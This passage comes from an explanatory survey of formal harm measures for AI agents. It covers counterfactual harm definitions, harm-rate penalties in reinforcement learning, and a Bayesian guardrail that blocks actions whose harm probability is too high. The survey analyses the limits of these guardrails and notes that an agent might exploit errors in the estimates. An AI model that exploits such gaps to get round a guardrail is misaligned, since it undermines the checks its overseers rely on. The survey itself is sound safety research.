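The result can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues consider a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more badly. If that was the car's only other option, the swerve harmed Bob under their definition, but it was not "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Bob believes he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but doesn't settle the dispute.

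### How much harm?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. If an action causes outcome o rather than a better outcome o′, and d is the default utility, the harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

When there are several alternatives, the largest value counts. If the default utility is that of a cured patient, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0% and 10%. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 would have survived on treatment 2. All 20 deaths after treatment 2 count, including the 10 patients who would have died of the disease, because the drug killed them first.

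Treatment 1 is less harmful under both methods, but it harms patients under only one of them. Richens and colleagues reply that people normally judge a drug's harms against no treatment, so a drug that works less well than another for some patients should be called less effective rather than harmful.

Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. If treatment 2 were the only one available, minimising harm would mean letting half the patients die instead of a fifth. Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit, so whether their doctor would give the treatment depends on λ. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so it beats no treatment only if λ is below 3. At the λ of 100 used in the dose experiment, the doctor would withhold it. The objection is serious at the values of λ that Richens and colleagues consider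 appropriate for medicine.

A default utility can produce similar results. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would restore full health, a utility of 1, but has a probability p of killing the patient, a utility of 0. With a default of 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, so surgery is less harmful if p is below 0.5. If the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimising harm then rules out surgery even if p is one in a million. Beckers and colleagues see this as a way to express the view that nobody should risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain, but many patients would take that risk.

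The paper also questions whether expected harm is the right total. People often treat very small risks as zero, and a weighting function can reproduce this. In the paper's example, driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. If the weighting function rounds both risks to zero, the faster car counts as less harmful. Buyers may want that, but over a billion trips the faster car would cause about 1,000 deaths instead of 500, so this weighting is a poor rule for a manufacturer.

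For harm to many people, the paper suggests adding a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The penalty discourages policies that spare most people by concentrating harm on a few, but someone has to list the groups in advance.

### What data cannot reveal

Trial records for the two treatments would show a recovery rate of 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug. They would not show which patients would have recovered anyway. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit instead:

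P(dies if treated, lives if untreated) ≤ the smaller of P(dies if treated) and P(lives if untreated)

The limit is 20% for both treatments, so an agent that relied on it alone would be equally cautious about both, although treatment 1 harms nobody.

The same gap can appear in the server example. Suppose waiting leads to a disk failure and a loss of 100 on one night in ten, and to no loss on the others, so the average loss is still 10. If the disk fails on exactly the nights that lead to an audit, deleting the logs replaces a loss of 100 with a loss of 60 and does no harm relative to waiting. If the failures and audits never coincide, the expected harm is 0.1 × 60 = 6. Each action's average loss is the same in both cases.

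Outcomes alone are not enough, but measuring the hidden causes can supply the missing information. The company could learn how often audits and disk failures coincide by recording whether auditors later ask for old logs when the agent waits, provided that the agent's choice doesn't affect when audits happen. Similarly, an allergy test would identify the patients whom treatment 2 would kill.

### Penalising the harm rate

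Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the comparison into an agent that makes a series of decisions. The harm rate is the probability that an action turns out worse for an individual than a reference action would have. The agent maximises

outcome − β × harm rate

added up over time with discounting, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

They illustrate the idea with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of a quarter. At the second step, surgery improves the average outcome by only 0.25 per patient and harms two of the four, so any β above 0.5 makes the agent switch to medication.

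The harm rate again treats harm as binary, so a patient who would have been slightly better off on medication counts as much as one paralysed by surgery. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which averages the size of the loss, and show how to use it in the penalty, but their main results concern the rate.

To estimate that rate, the method needs to know how a patient's outcomes under two actions are related. Li and colleagues assume a form for this relationship and a correlation ρ, which they acknowledge nobody can estimate from the observed data. If outcomes follow a normal distribution,

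harm rate = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and zero if ρ is 1. The same data are compatible with all three. Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ.

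They prove two guarantees, which also require that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and its result. The first limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the penalised objective. The shortfall comes from errors in the estimated harm rate, errors in learning from limited data, and stopping after a limited number of rounds. This limit can be very loose over long periods because one of its terms contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The second guarantee limits the difference in harm between the learned policy and that best policy, provided the best action is usually clearly better than the next best. It doesn't limit the harm itself, because the best policy may still cause a lot of harm if β is small.

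Li and colleagues then tested the method on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. These results are for ρ = 0:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| No harm penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

With β = 5, the harm rate fell by 70% and the outcome by 16%. At higher values of ρ, the same β gave harm rates of about 11%, so the improvement did not depend on one assumption about the correlation. But the comparison across values of ρ is hard to interpret, because the paper reports a harm rate of 26.8% for the unpenalised policy at every ρ, although by its own formula this rate should change too.

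### A limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent with many competing theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts a probability of harm for a proposed action. The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no event but leaves open what counts as harm. A guardrail, a check that runs before each action, should reject the action if its true probability of harm is too high. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic of the theories that remain plausible.

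The agent starts with a prior probability for each theory, updates it as data arrive, and ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by a plausible theory. This holds even if the agent's actions influence the data it collects.

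Suppose the agent on the server has three theories about audits, which began with equal priors:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance that a deletion leads to a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits are rare | 0.6 | 2% |
| Audits are occasional | 0.3 | 10% |
| Audits are frequent | 0.1 | 40% |

The average risk is 8.2%. With α = 0.2, the last theory is too implausible to count, since 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and the limit on the risk is 10%. With a prior of one third, the proof guarantees this limit with a probability of only about 40%. With α = 0.05, that probability rises to about 85%, but all three theories count and the limit rises to 40%, which makes the agent more cautious.

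The proof assumes that the true theory is among those the agent considers. Choosing α also requires some idea of the true theory's prior probability, which nobody knows. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source and no two theories make identical predictions, a simpler rule works: multiply each theory's probability by the risk it predicts, and use the theory with the largest product. This rule is only guaranteed to work after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

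Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. The agent knows each option's features but has to learn how they determine the reward, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options with a true risk of 50%. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the guardrail to averaging, except where a guarantee matters more than reward.

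As with a probabilistic shield, the limit applies to each action, not the whole run, so 25 actions with a 10% risk each would lead to an explosion in 93% of games. Bengio and colleagues list further problems to solve before the method could protect a real system, including how to calculate the probabilities of so many theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

The guardrail could use counterfactual harm as its yes-or-no event, such as the death of a patient who would have lived without treatment. But theories that differ only about what would have happened otherwise predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. In the two-city example, an agent that could not tell which city it was in would keep both theories about drug B, one in which the drug's harm is zero and one in which it is 20%. If α were small enough to include both, the limit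 would stay at 20% however many patients the agent treated.
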